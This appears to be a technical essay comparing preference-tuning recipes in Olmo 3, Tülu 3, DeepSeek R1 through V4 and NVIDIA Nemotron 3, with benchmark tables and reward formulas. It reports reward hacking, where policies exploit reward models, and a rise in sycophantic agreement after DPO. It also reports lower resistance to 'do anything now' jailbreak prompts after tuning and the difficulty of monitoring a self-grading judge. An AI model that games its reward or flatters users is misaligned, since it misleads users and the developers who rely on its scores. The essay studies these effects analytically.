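People had more influence on the choice of the final Olmo 3 checkpoint. In its chat pairs, the team limited the length difference between the preferred and rejected answers to 100 tokens, because both model judges and larger models tend to favour long answers. This lowered the Instruct model's mathematics scores after DPO, but staff who tried the models almost always preferred the more concise version, and the team chose it over the one with higher scores. It also performed better after reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens available for each response.

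### Learning from the gap between two answers

In Olmo 3's main source of preference pairs, Qwen3 32B writes the preferred response and Qwen3 0.6B, a much smaller model from the same family, writes the rejected one. This requires no judge. The larger model will sometimes give the worse answer, but the label is usually right.

The idea comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even when neither is better than what it already writes. Training a model to imitate an answer also teaches it the answer's flaws. DPO raises the log-probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one with equal weight, so the effects of whatever the two share tend to cancel. The remaining effect comes from the differences between them, and it can improve the model beyond the quality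 of the better answer.

A small experiment with Llama 3.2 3B shows the effect. The model originally wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The experiment also illustrates over-optimization, because the three-over-two pairs taught the model that more headings were better but included no example of too many.

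The gains in general ability were much smaller. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of answers written entirely by weaker models. SFT on the preferred answers lowered its average score on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. In another experiment, the preferred answers were the model's own and the rejected ones came from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on these pairs raised the average to 64.3, and reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. The researchers then repeated Tülu 3's preference tuning with preferred answers from a 3-billion-parameter model and rejected answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The resulting model matched Tülu 3's average performance without GPT-4o's ratings or any large model's answers.

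In Olmo 3's test with reasoning models, a 7-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered the average to 64.5, whereas DPO on the same answers, paired with rejected answers from Qwen3 0.6B, raised it to 72.9. This result is more surprising than the earlier ones because Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on these benchmarks and should have been a good model to imitate. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that its answers were worse than the examples already used in SFT. They did not test this explanation, but the comparison still shows that the gain from DPO depended on the rejected answers.

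Contrast between answers also mattered when a judge chose the winners. For the Instruct model, the team updated the Tülu 3 method by using a newer judge and having better models write the answers. The new pairs were no better than the old ones, and some versions were worse. The researchers suspected the answers were now all too good for the comparison to teach much. They then made sure each set included answers from weaker models, and used the worst answer as the loser instead of a random lower-rated one. These pairs clearly beat the older data, and combining them with the large-versus-small pairs worked better than using either kind alone.

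### Scores after each stage

The table gives scores for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often an LLM judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, with a correction for length. MATH contains competition math problems, and HumanEval+ tests short programs written by the model. The two teams ran some tests differently and used different safety suites, so the scores can be used to compare training stages of the same model, but not to compare the two models.

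| Skill and test | Tülu 3 8B, SFT | DPO | RLVR | Olmo 3 Think 7B, SFT | DPO | Final RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| Code (HumanEval+) | 81.4 | 78.6 | 79.2 | 88.2 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety (average) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

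Preference tuning helped most with chat. In Tülu 3, DPO raised the average over all twelve tests by 4.1 points, and AlpacaEval alone accounted for 1.8 of them. But AlpacaEval is also the test most like the training, since GPT-4o labelled the preference pairs and a language model also judges the answers in AlpacaEval. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to write answers that language models rate highly, even if users don't prefer them.

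The gains in mathematics largely did not carry over to an unseen test. Lambert and colleagues set aside a second group of tests and did not look at the scores on them while developing the recipe. DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 10.5 points on MATH, but only from 32.3 to 33.0 on the unseen mathematics test. The 70-billion-parameter model gained 8.6 points on MATH and lost 0.3 on the unseen test. The researchers think formatting was the main reason, because their models had learned to write mathematics in the notation required for MATH, even where it was unhelpful. Instruction following improved more on the unseen tests, rising from 17.6 to 23.9 on constraints unlike those in IFEval.

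DPO barely changed some scores. Tülu 3 scored 29.3 on PopQA, a test of obscure facts, both before and after DPO. Olmo 3 Think's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 74.9 to 74.8.

Tülu 3's safety score fell, mainly because the model became easier to trick. On a set of prompts that use "do anything now" role-play to get around refusals, the score dropped from 88.3 to 69.7 after DPO and to 62.0 after RLVR. The model became slightly better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones that resemble them, and its score on that test rose from 90.4 to 92.4. So DPO seems to have traded a lot of resistance to attack for slightly fewer needless refusals.

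In Olmo 3 Think, DPO improved harder reasoning but lowered scores on instruction following and MATH. It raised the score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition from 57.6 to 62.7 and on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, from 67.8 to 75.1. These gains are well above the variation Ettinger and colleagues measured between repeated runs, which was about half a point or less on both kinds of test. The two-point fall on IFEval, which tests instruction following, is less certain because those scores varied by about 0.9 points, but the 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar fall. Reinforcement learning more than made up the losses on both IFEval and MATH.

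None of these tests measures sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on both kinds of pair. Its rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO, and the increase persisted through reinforcement learning. Training only on the large-versus-small pairs produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on the GPT-judged pairs. A model trained on the contrast between two other models can evidently learn more than the difference in ability that the developers intended.

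### Does preference tuning still matter after reinforcement learning?

To test whether reinforcement learning would have reached the same scores without DPO, Ettinger and colleagues ran this last stage both with and without DPO before it. On ten tests, the 7-billion-parameter Think model averaged 70.1 after SFT, 72.7 after SFT and DPO, 71.9 after SFT and reinforcement learning, and 74.1 after all three. DPO added 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and 2.2 points with it, so the gains from the two stages were mostly additive. These averages come from single runs of 1,000 steps, and longer training might narrow the gap.

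The benefit of DPO also depended on the skill. On tests that reinforcement learning targeted directly, the models with and without DPO often finished with similar scores. On AlpacaEval, which reinforcement learning did little to improve, the DPO model kept its lead. DPO also raised the share of AIME problems that the model could solve at least once in up to 32 attempts, which gave reinforcement learning more correct solutions to reward. This increase suggests that DPO did more than make the model's usual answers more consistent.

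However, longer reinforcement learning can erase what preference tuning added. The 32-billion-parameter Think model's AlpacaEval score rose from 69.1 after SFT to 78.6 after DPO, then fell to 74.2 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. Ai2 later continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1. This model scored higher on mathematics and instruction following, but its AlpacaEval score fell back to 69.1, even though the training mix included chat answers graded by an LLM judge.

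### How much data, whose answers, which algorithm

More preference data helped Tülu 3 when it came with additional prompts, but making more pairs from the same prompts did not help. Expanding a dataset of 64,000 prompts from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by recombining the answers hardly changed average performance. Prompts the model had not seen during SFT worked slightly better than those it had, though the best mix contained both.

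In Olmo 3, the best number of preference pairs varied by task, and training on more than that lowered the score, so the team tuned the dataset's size. Scores may have fallen because each extra pair, which contrasts a large model's response with a small model's, pushes the model further in much the same direction. The subject of the prompts poorly predicted what the model would learn. Adding more coding prompts to Olmo 3's mix lowered its coding scores, and Tülu 3's pairs made to improve mathematics and coding did not improve those skills.

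The evidence is mixed on whether preference pairs should include answers from the model being trained. With the prompts held fixed, Tülu 3 did better when some answers came from its own SFT model than when all came from other models, which supports the usual advice to collect on-policy data. But only 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs in the final mix for the 8-billion-parameter model are labeled on-policy. All the answers in Olmo 3 Think's pairs came from Qwen models, so pairs with a strong contrast between answers can work without on-policy data.

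Lambert and colleagues also compared algorithms, using an early SFT model with an average score of 55.7. Of eleven combinations of algorithm and settings, only two beat that score. Both used a form of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer:

loss = −log sigmoid((β/|y_w|) · log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − (β/|y_l|) · log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

Here |y_w| and |y_l| are the lengths of the winner and the loser. Without dividing by length, raising every token's log-probability by 0.01 adds 5 to the log-ratio of a 500-token answer but 1 to that of a 100-token answer, so length affects how easily the model can reduce the loss. With the division, both increase by 0.01. The best run scored 57.3 after one pass over the data. A run with three passes and otherwise identical settings scored 53.4, well below the model without preference tuning.

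A later experiment compared DPO with PPO more carefully, by training a reward model on the same pairs that DPO used and running PPO on the same prompts. PPO's average score was slightly below DPO's. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO took 4 hours on one, a 14-fold difference in machine time. The researchers trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and acknowledge that more work might have put PPO ahead. The result therefore supports choosing DPO to save compute, as Meta's experience with Llama 3 also did, but it doesn't show that DPO's best achievable score is higher. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, an account from a member of the team, likewise defends DPO as stable, easy to iterate on and light on compute.

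Two other uses of preferences brought too little benefit to be worthwhile. Rejection sampling, central to Meta's Llama 3, brought minimal gains for the computation it took, and the researchers found that publicly available models were often poor at picking the best answer. They also tried an online version of DPO, in which a reward model compared new answers from the policy during training. It brought little or no improvement in school mathematics and lowered the MATH score. Both attempts were limited, and Meta had stronger models and its own human comparisons to work with.

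### What carries over to frontier models

Results from the largest Tülu 3 model partly test whether DPO's effects depend on model size. DPO raised AlpacaEval scores by 21.1 points at 8 billion parameters, 23.3 at 70 billion and 19.4 at 405 billion, while safety scores fell by 5.9, 5.4 and 2.2 points, respectively. It raised MATH scores by 10.5 points at 8 billion parameters and 8.6 at 70 billion, but lowered them by 3.5 at 405 billion. RLVR then raised the largest model's MATH score above its level before DPO. At 70 billion parameters, changing only the random seed moved the SFT average by up to 2.6 points, which is large compared with DPO's average gain of 3.6.

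The source of the answers is a bigger obstacle. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 learned largely from stronger models, and a frontier developer may have no stronger model to learn from. In the experiment closest to that situation, Llama 3.1 8B learned to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller model from the same family, which raised its average score by just 0.4 points. More encouragingly, Geng and colleagues matched Tülu 3 using weak answers, but their starting model had already gone through SFT on many answers from GPT-4o.

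These recipes also don't show what human preferences would add. People can notice things that a model judge overlooks. Ai2 also made only one pass over a fixed set of pairs, whereas Meta kept collecting new comparisons. Ai2's measurements are therefore better evidence of which side effects to look for than of how much a frontier model would benefit. DeepSeek's stage-by-stage scores for R1, a much larger reasoning model, are one of the few public comparisons.

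## DeepSeek R1 to V4: from a brief preference stage to a model that judges itself

DeepSeek has described how it trained three generations of large reasoning models, and it used preferences differently in each. R1, released in January 2025, received preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of its training. V3.2, from December 2025, received them alongside verifiable rewards in one long run. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) dates V4 to April 2026. For that model, DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models and had the policy grade its own answers.

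*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest of the three accounts. Nature published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the reviewers' comments led the team to clarify technical details, including the kinds of data it had trained the model on.

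### How DeepSeek trained R1

Guo and colleagues began with an experiment called R1-Zero. They took the base model of DeepSeek-V3, skipped SFT, and ran GRPO with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. They avoided reward models at this stage because they had seen policies exploit them in long runs and because retraining them takes a lot of compute. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions.

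R1 went through four stages. The first was SFT on a few thousand examples of reasoning, which produced a checkpoint called Dev1. R1-Zero supplied the raw solutions, annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The second stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, produced Dev2. It included an extra reward equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward slightly lowered coding scores but kept the model from mixing languages. Readers' preference for one language at a time was simple enough to write as a rule, so training for it required no preference data.

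For the third stage, the researchers returned to the base model and ran SFT on about 800,000 examples, which produced Dev3. Roughly 600,000 of these were solutions sampled from the previous stage's checkpoint. The researchers selected them much as Meta did in its rejection sampling, but kept every correct solution instead of only the one a reward model scored highest. Where no rule could check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference solution. The other 200,000 examples covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and many came from DeepSeek-V3's own training set.

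The last stage was a second round of reinforcement learning, lasting 1,700 steps. For the first 1,300, the rewards came from rules. General prompts and preference rewards were added only in the final 400.

### Whose preferences they were

DeepSeek-V3 labelled the helpfulness pairs. The researchers showed it a user's question and two candidate answers, and asked it to write its own answer, look for mistakes in the other two, and then choose one of five verdicts, ranging from the first answer being "significantly better" to the second being "significantly better". Models can favour whichever answer comes first, so DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the order chosen at random. The researchers averaged the four judgements and kept a pair only if the difference in score exceeded 1. The scoring is not spelled out, but if a slight preference counts as 1 and a strong one as 2, which seems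 likely, four slight preferences would not have been enough. The researchers also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset.

DeepSeek trained a scalar reward model for one pass over the remaining 66,000 pairs. The prompts came from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data, and none was a reasoning problem.

The safety reward model learned from 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. Guo and colleagues do not say whether people or a model labeled the answers. Because each answer was labeled individually, the safety model learned to separate acceptable from unacceptable answers, whereas the helpfulness model learned only which of two answers was better.

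Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only the matching reward model scored the answers to it. This was simpler than Llama 2's method, in which a low safety score could override the helpfulness score on any prompt. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to keep the preference reward from interfering with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the reasoning too.

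Preference tuning in R1 was therefore largely AI feedback. People shaped the model mainly through SFT, by rewriting and checking examples.

### Why the preference rewards stopped after 400 steps

Guo and colleagues say they kept the preference stage brief because of reward hacking. They found that more steps with the preference reward could lead the policy to exploit the reward model, and they plot a run in which the helpfulness reward keeps rising while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, declines. Gao and colleagues had measured the same over-optimization in much smaller models.

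The plot shows that the policy got worse at programming, but the reward model was never meant to measure programming, so the decline is weaker evidence of reward hacking than it looks. The policy may have found answers that scored well without being helpful. Or its answers to general questions may have improved while it lost some skill at programming, much as InstructGPT lost some skill at reading comprehension. To tell these apart, the researchers would have needed people to judge the general answers over the course of the run, and they report no such test. Either explanation is a reason to stop training early.

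The other usual safeguard, the penalty for moving away from the reference model, was very weak. Its weight β was 0.001 in the first round of reinforcement learning, and the second round kept most of the same settings. Even a β of 0.1 hardly restrained the optimal policy in the earlier two-answer example. The first round also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep the model close to its starting point. The number of training steps therefore became the main limit on how far the policy could exploit the reward model's errors.

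*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include R1, explains the timing differently. It describes the early stages as protecting fragile reasoning skills, and holds that preference rewards became feasible only once those skills were solid. This is plausible, but DeepSeek did not test it by introducing the preference rewards earlier.

Guo and colleagues present the short run as a stopgap. They write that a model-assigned reward becomes easier to exploit as training goes on, and that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing. For these tasks they used human-made examples and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, and hoped that a more robust reward model would eventually remove this limit.

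### Scores after each stage

The table shows how R1-Zero and the four R1 checkpoints scored. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, uses a language model to compare different answers to the same user prompt. The Codeforces rating works like a chess rating.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 (first SFT) | Dev2 (reasoning RL) | Dev3 (second SFT) | R1 (final RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
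| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |

In the last stage, AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 points and Arena-Hard by 16.7, while AIME, MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench each rose by less than two. The earlier round of reinforcement learning, between Dev1 and Dev2, used no preference rewards. In that round, AIME rose by 15 points and LiveCodeBench by 6, but AlpacaEval rose by only 5.7 and Arena-Hard fell by 3.8. Rewards for correct answers evidently did little to improve chat, so most of the last stage's chat gains probably came from the 400 steps with preference rewards.

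The table is not enough to confirm this, because the last stage also included 1,300 steps without preference rewards. DeepSeek published no scores from the point where those rewards began, and no run of the same length without them. The Codeforces rating also rose by 283 points in the last stage, more than in any earlier one, although Guo and colleagues describe the gains in code and mathematics as marginal. A reward for helpful answers to general questions probably did not cause that rise, especially since more of that reward goes with worse Codeforces results in their own plot. The 1,300 steps of rule-based training are a more likely cause, and they may have contributed to the chat scores as well.

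Chat scores can also improve without preference rewards. After SFT on just a few thousand well-written examples, Dev1 scored 25.4 points higher on AlpacaEval than R1-Zero, almost exactly the same gain as in the last stage. Much of what an AlpacaEval judge rewards seems to be readable presentation, which a model can learn by imitation.

The chat tests also closely resemble the training. DeepSeek-V3 labelled the helpfulness pairs using judging prompts in the Arena-Hard format, and GPT-4 Turbo then judged the finished model on Arena-Hard. The two judges had much the same instructions, so part of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that language models rate highly under those instructions. DeepSeek showed the judge only R1's final answers, which kept the long reasoning from influencing the verdict but didn't correct for any bias the two judges share.

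In January 2025, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and an experimental Gemini model on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The ranking adjusts for length and formatting, so people evidently liked R1 for more than the length of its answers. But they voted only on the finished model, so the votes can't show which training stage was responsible.

On DeepSeek's internal safety test, 25.2% of R1's answers were unsafe, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3. Guo and colleagues do not give safety scores for each training stage, so the safety reward may have helped, but not enough. In its deployed service, DeepSeek supplements preference tuning with a filter that sends suspicious conversations to DeepSeek-V3 for review, which reduced R1's rate of unsafe answers to 8.5%.

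### V3.2: preferences mixed into the main run

Eleven months later, DeepSeek no longer left preference training until the end. The recipe in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) starts with separate specialist models for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning and three kinds of agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. There were also specialists for writing and general question answering. Each specialist went through large-scale reinforcement learning in its own field, then generated training examples for the final model. After SFT on these examples, the final model was only slightly worse than the specialists, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

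That further training was a single stage of GRPO, lasting thousands of steps, that combined reasoning, agentic tasks and human preferences. DeepSeek says it combined them because a model trained in successive stages tends to forget what it learned in earlier ones. Reasoning and agentic tasks had rule-based rewards. For general tasks, a generative reward model graded each answer against a rubric written for that prompt. DeepSeek does not describe how it trained this grader, which may have been an ordinary LLM judge.

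R1's helpfulness model reduced DeepSeek-V3's preferences to a single score, which a policy could exploit through any habit that tended to raise it. A separate rubric for each prompt restricts the grader to stated criteria that vary between prompts, so no single habit will satisfy all of them. This may be why DeepSeek dropped the 400-step limit. However, *DeepSeek-V3.2* does not discuss the limit, report whether reward hacking recurred, or give scores with and without the rubric rewards.

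### V4: the policy as its own reward model

For V4, DeepSeek kept the specialists but changed how it combined them. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each specialist went through SFT and then GRPO with rewards suited to its field. A single final model then learned from more than ten specialists through on-policy distillation, which replaced V3.2's mixed stage of reinforcement learning. Lambert and Timbers link the spread of such recipes to the way mathematics, coding and agentic training tend to interfere with one another in a single run.

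As a result, preferences affect the final model indirectly. Graders score answers while DeepSeek trains the specialists, but in the final stage the model is trained only to match the specialists' word probabilities. It has no score to exploit at that stage, though it can still inherit any bad behavior that a specialist learned from its grader.

The grader is the more radical change. *DeepSeek-V4* divides tasks into those that are easy to verify, for which rules and test cases suffice, and those that are hard to verify, for which developers have traditionally trained a scalar reward model on large amounts of human annotation. DeepSeek says it replaced scalar models with reinforcement-learning data that includes rubrics and a generative reward model that evaluates the answers. The policy itself acts as this reward model, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train its answering and judging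 together.

A user might request a letter that warmly declines a wedding invitation in under 150 words. The rubric's criteria might be a clear refusal, a warm tone and the right length. The network writes a group of letters. Then, in its second role as judge, it reasons about how well each letter meets the criteria and scores it. GRPO then makes the higher-scoring letters more probable. To train the judging role, DeepSeek needs an independent standard for a good verdict. The natural choice would be to reward verdicts that agree with human annotations, but *DeepSeek-V4* does not specify the reward.

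DeepSeek claims that the model's reasoning ability carries over into its judging, making the scores highly robust, and that the method achieves superior performance with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The method therefore still uses human judgement, but less of it. DeepSeek does not say how many annotations it used, so the size of the reduction is unknown, and it does not describe what the annotators did. They might have ranked answers, graded them or written rubrics, and each would give people a different kind of influence over the result.

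No ablation supports either claim. DeepSeek does not compare the method with a scalar reward model or a separate generative one, or test it with different amounts of human annotation. It also doesn't report how often the policy's verdicts agree with people's. DeepSeek reported scores from each stage for R1, but for V4 it gives post-training results only for finished models and includes neither AlpacaEval nor Arena-Hard. The description of the method is good evidence of what DeepSeek did, but only the company's own assertion supports the word "superior".

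### When a model rewards its own errors

A model that judges its own answers may miss the errors it made in writing them. The harm depends on how those errors are distributed within a group of answers. Suppose the policy writes four answers about a historical event, two with the right date and two with a wrong one, and then, as judge, accepts the wrong date and rejects the right one. If it scores accepted answers 1 and rejected answers 0, the wrong answers get advantages of 1 and the right ones get −1, so training makes the wrong date more common. If all four answers had the wrong date, they would get equal scores and therefore advantages of 0, so training on them would not make the error more or less common.

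So self-grading does most harm where the policy is inconsistent and its grading favours worse answers. General leniency matters much less, because it raises every score in a group and so cancels out. A bias toward particular features, such as a confident tone or phrases the model often uses, is more harmful because some answers in a group will have more of them than others.

The design also has advantages. Checking a letter against three criteria is easier than writing a good one, so a model may catch mistakes as a judge that it makes as a writer, in which case self-grading corrects errors. A rubric that included the right date would also have prevented the failure in the example. And because the judge changes along with the policy, it is less likely to meet unfamiliar kinds of answers, which Gao and colleagues blamed for over-optimization.

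But a judge that changes is harder to monitor. With a fixed reward model, a rising score means that the policy is producing more of whatever that model rewards. When the judge is also in training, a rising score could mean that the answers are better or that the judge now gives higher scores to answers of the same quality. The researchers working on R1 noticed a problem because they could compare the reward with Codeforces results. The equivalent for writing would be regular checks against fresh human judgements. Because the set of annotations is small, it is important to know whether DeepSeek kept any aside for this purpose. *DeepSeek-V4* does not mention such checks.

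On 30 professional tasks in Chinese, human annotators who did not know which model had written which answer rated V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, as good as or better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 63% of cases. This is some evidence against serious failure, since a specialist that had learned only to score well by its own judgments would be unlikely to produce a model that performs this well. The annotators also found that V4-Pro sometimes overlooked formatting instructions and was worse at condensing long texts. The formatting weakness is a little surprising, because such instructions are easy to put in a rubric.

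DeepSeek also compared the models' Chinese writing. V4-Pro beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on writing quality in 77.5% of 2,837 creative tasks, and won 62.7% of 3,170 everyday ones. On 196 harder prompts, with complex instructions or several turns of conversation, it lost to Claude Opus 4.5 by 52.0% to 45.9%. DeepSeek labels these as internal evaluations and does not identify the judges, so they carry less weight than the blind ratings.

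The closest thing to a comparison of the recipes is a test on 956 questions that required searching for information. V4-Pro won 28.1% of the time, V3.2 won 10.4%, and the rest were ties. V4-Pro's lead was smaller when users wanted a recommendation or a comparison of options, where good answers depend more on judgement. But V4-Pro also has a different architecture and 1.6 trillion parameters to V3.2's 671 billion, so its lead is weak evidence that the new grader helped. To isolate the grader's effect, DeepSeek could train the same writing specialist twice, once on its own verdicts and once on a separate judge's, and have people compare the results blind.

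## NVIDIA Nemotron 3: a chat teacher trained on human preferences

DeepSeek has said little about how it trained V4's judge. NVIDIA has published this step for its Nemotron 3 models, including the reward formula. Nemotron 3 Nano came out in December 2025 with 30 billion parameters, Super in March 2026 with 120 billion, and Ultra in June with 550 billion. Nemotron 3.5 Super, also with 120 billion, followed in October. All four are mixture-of-experts models that use about a tenth of their parameters for each token.

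Over these ten months, NVIDIA changed where it used preference tuning in the recipe. Nano had a separate RLHF stage between two rounds of RLVR. For Super, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA used the preference reward throughout the main reinforcement-learning run and then again in an RLHF-only stage. From Ultra onwards, the company used RLHF to train a chat specialist, which served as one of several teachers for the final model.

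### Training the reward model

NVIDIA's GenRM reads a conversation, the user's latest request and two candidate answers. It writes the strengths and weaknesses of both answers, then scores each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. It also gives the pair a ranking score, from 1 if the first answer is far better to 6 if the second is. The ranking scale has no midpoint, so the GenRM has to favour one answer.

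For Nano, NVIDIA started from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba with 235 billion parameters, and trained it with GRPO. The model judged each pair eight times, and each judgement earned a reward for being close to the recorded labels:

reward = −10·F − |p_1 − h_1| − |p_2 − h_2| − |p_r − h_r|

F is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. The GenRM's two helpfulness scores are p_1 and p_2, its ranking score is p_r, and the corresponding labels are h_1, h_2 and h_r. Suppose the labels are 4 for the first answer, 2 for the second and 2 for the ranking. A judgement of 5, 2 and 1 is off by one point on both the first answer and the ranking, so its reward is −2. The reward for a judgement of 3, 3 and 4 is −4. GRPO then makes judgements like the first one more likely.

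The basic Bradley–Terry loss uses only which answer won. This reward also uses how good each answer was and how clear the preference was, and it gives partial credit for near misses. When a label is uncertain, the guess that minimizes the expected absolute error is the median, so the reward encourages the GenRM to avoid extreme scores on pairs people would disagree about. The reward does not depend on the written reasoning, so the reasoning improves only insofar as better reasoning leads to better scores.

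Most of the labels came from people. NVIDIA used *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human annotations across many tasks and languages, and the commercially usable part of a public set of Chatbot Arena votes. It added synthetic safety examples for Nano and newer human preferences for Super. It showed the GenRM each pair in both orders so that the model would not learn to favour either position.

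The finished GenRM is weakest on chat, where preference tuning most depends on it because verifiable rewards are rarely available. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers. On NVIDIA's model card, which the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces, the Nano GenRM scores 96.9 on the mathematics part of this test but only 76.5 on chat, where it picks the wrong answer in nearly a quarter of pairs. The gap is similar on JudgeBench, a comparable test, where it scores 95.2 on code and 78.6 on knowledge.

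### From comparisons to rewards

GRPO needs one reward for each answer, but the GenRM scores answers in pairs. For Nano, the policy generated 16 answers to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. Comparing them all would have taken a lot of compute, because the GenRM generates reasoning for each comparison. NVIDIA instead arranged the answers in a circle and compared each with the next, which took 16 comparisons. Every answer appeared once in first position and once in second, and its base reward was the average of its two helpfulness scores.

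If both answers in a pair got the same helpfulness score, NVIDIA used the ranking score to break the tie. It added 3.5 minus the ranking score to the first answer's score and subtracted the same amount from the second's. With two scores of 4 and a ranking of 2, the scores become 5.5 and 2.5. The tiebreak can therefore leave tied answers further apart than untied ones. Here the gap is 3, while a pair scored 5 and 4 with the same ranking keeps its gap of 1.

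In the circle, an answer's score also depends partly on which answers it happens to be paired with. The GenRM receives both answers before it scores either, so a mediocre answer may score higher beside a poor one than beside a good one. A second NVIDIA team, which trained another model from Nano's pretrained base, compared all 120 pairs to get a higher-quality signal (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Nemotron-Cascade 2*).

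For 3.5 Super, NVIDIA removed the luck from these comparisons with less computation. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) explains that the GenRM compared every answer from the policy with one fixed answer to the same prompt, written by Google's open model Gemma 4 31B. All the answers in a group are then judged against the same answer, which takes one comparison each if the GenRM judges each pair once. The scores may bunch together once the policy reliably beats Gemma, which would leave GRPO less to learn from.

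### Holding down length

During Nano's RLHF, responses quickly grew longer. Most of the growth was in the reasoning that the policy wrote before its answer. NVIDIA did not count this as reward hacking because the GenRM was never given that reasoning. The policy was using more computation to get better scores, much as reasoning models do on mathematics problems, but most chat prompts do not need the extra computation.

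NVIDIA's remedy compares lengths within each group of 16. For the reasoning part of a response, with length ℓ, it computes

w = 1 − (ℓ − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

where ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the shortest and longest reasoning in the group. The shortest gets 1 and the longest gets 0. NVIDIA subtracts the group's average w, multiplies the result by 0.5 and adds it to the reward, then does the same for the length of the final answer. There is also a bonus of 0.5 for the response with the shortest reasoning and another for the one with the shortest answer, but only if the response's base reward is in roughly the top fifth of the group. NVIDIA found that verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy.

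Because the comparison is relative, responses to a hard question don't all lose reward for needing long reasoning. But the gap between the shortest and longest response in each part is always 0.5, whether they differ by ten tokens or ten thousand. A response that is shortest in both parts gains a full point over one that is longest in both, and up to two points with the bonuses. That is a large difference on a helpfulness scale of 1 to 5, so the policy was maximizing a mixture of predicted human preference and NVIDIA's own preference for short responses.

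### Larger policies and larger reward models

Ultra was larger than the Qwen-based GenRM that would have had to evaluate it. NVIDIA lists a 235-billion-parameter GenRM for Super, the same size as Nano's GenRM. The table compares the total parameters of each policy and its reward model.

| Policy | Policy's parameters | GenRM's parameters | GenRM size relative to policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion | 235 billion | 7.8 |
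| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | 235 billion | 2.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 550 billion | 1.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 120 billion | 550 billion | 4.6 |

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) explains the switch. As policies became larger and more capable, NVIDIA saw them increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model during RLHF, particularly when the reward model was smaller or less capable. Reward models that reason before scoring helped, but "substantial failure cases" remained, so NVIDIA trained a new GenRM on more data, starting from Ultra's SFT checkpoint.

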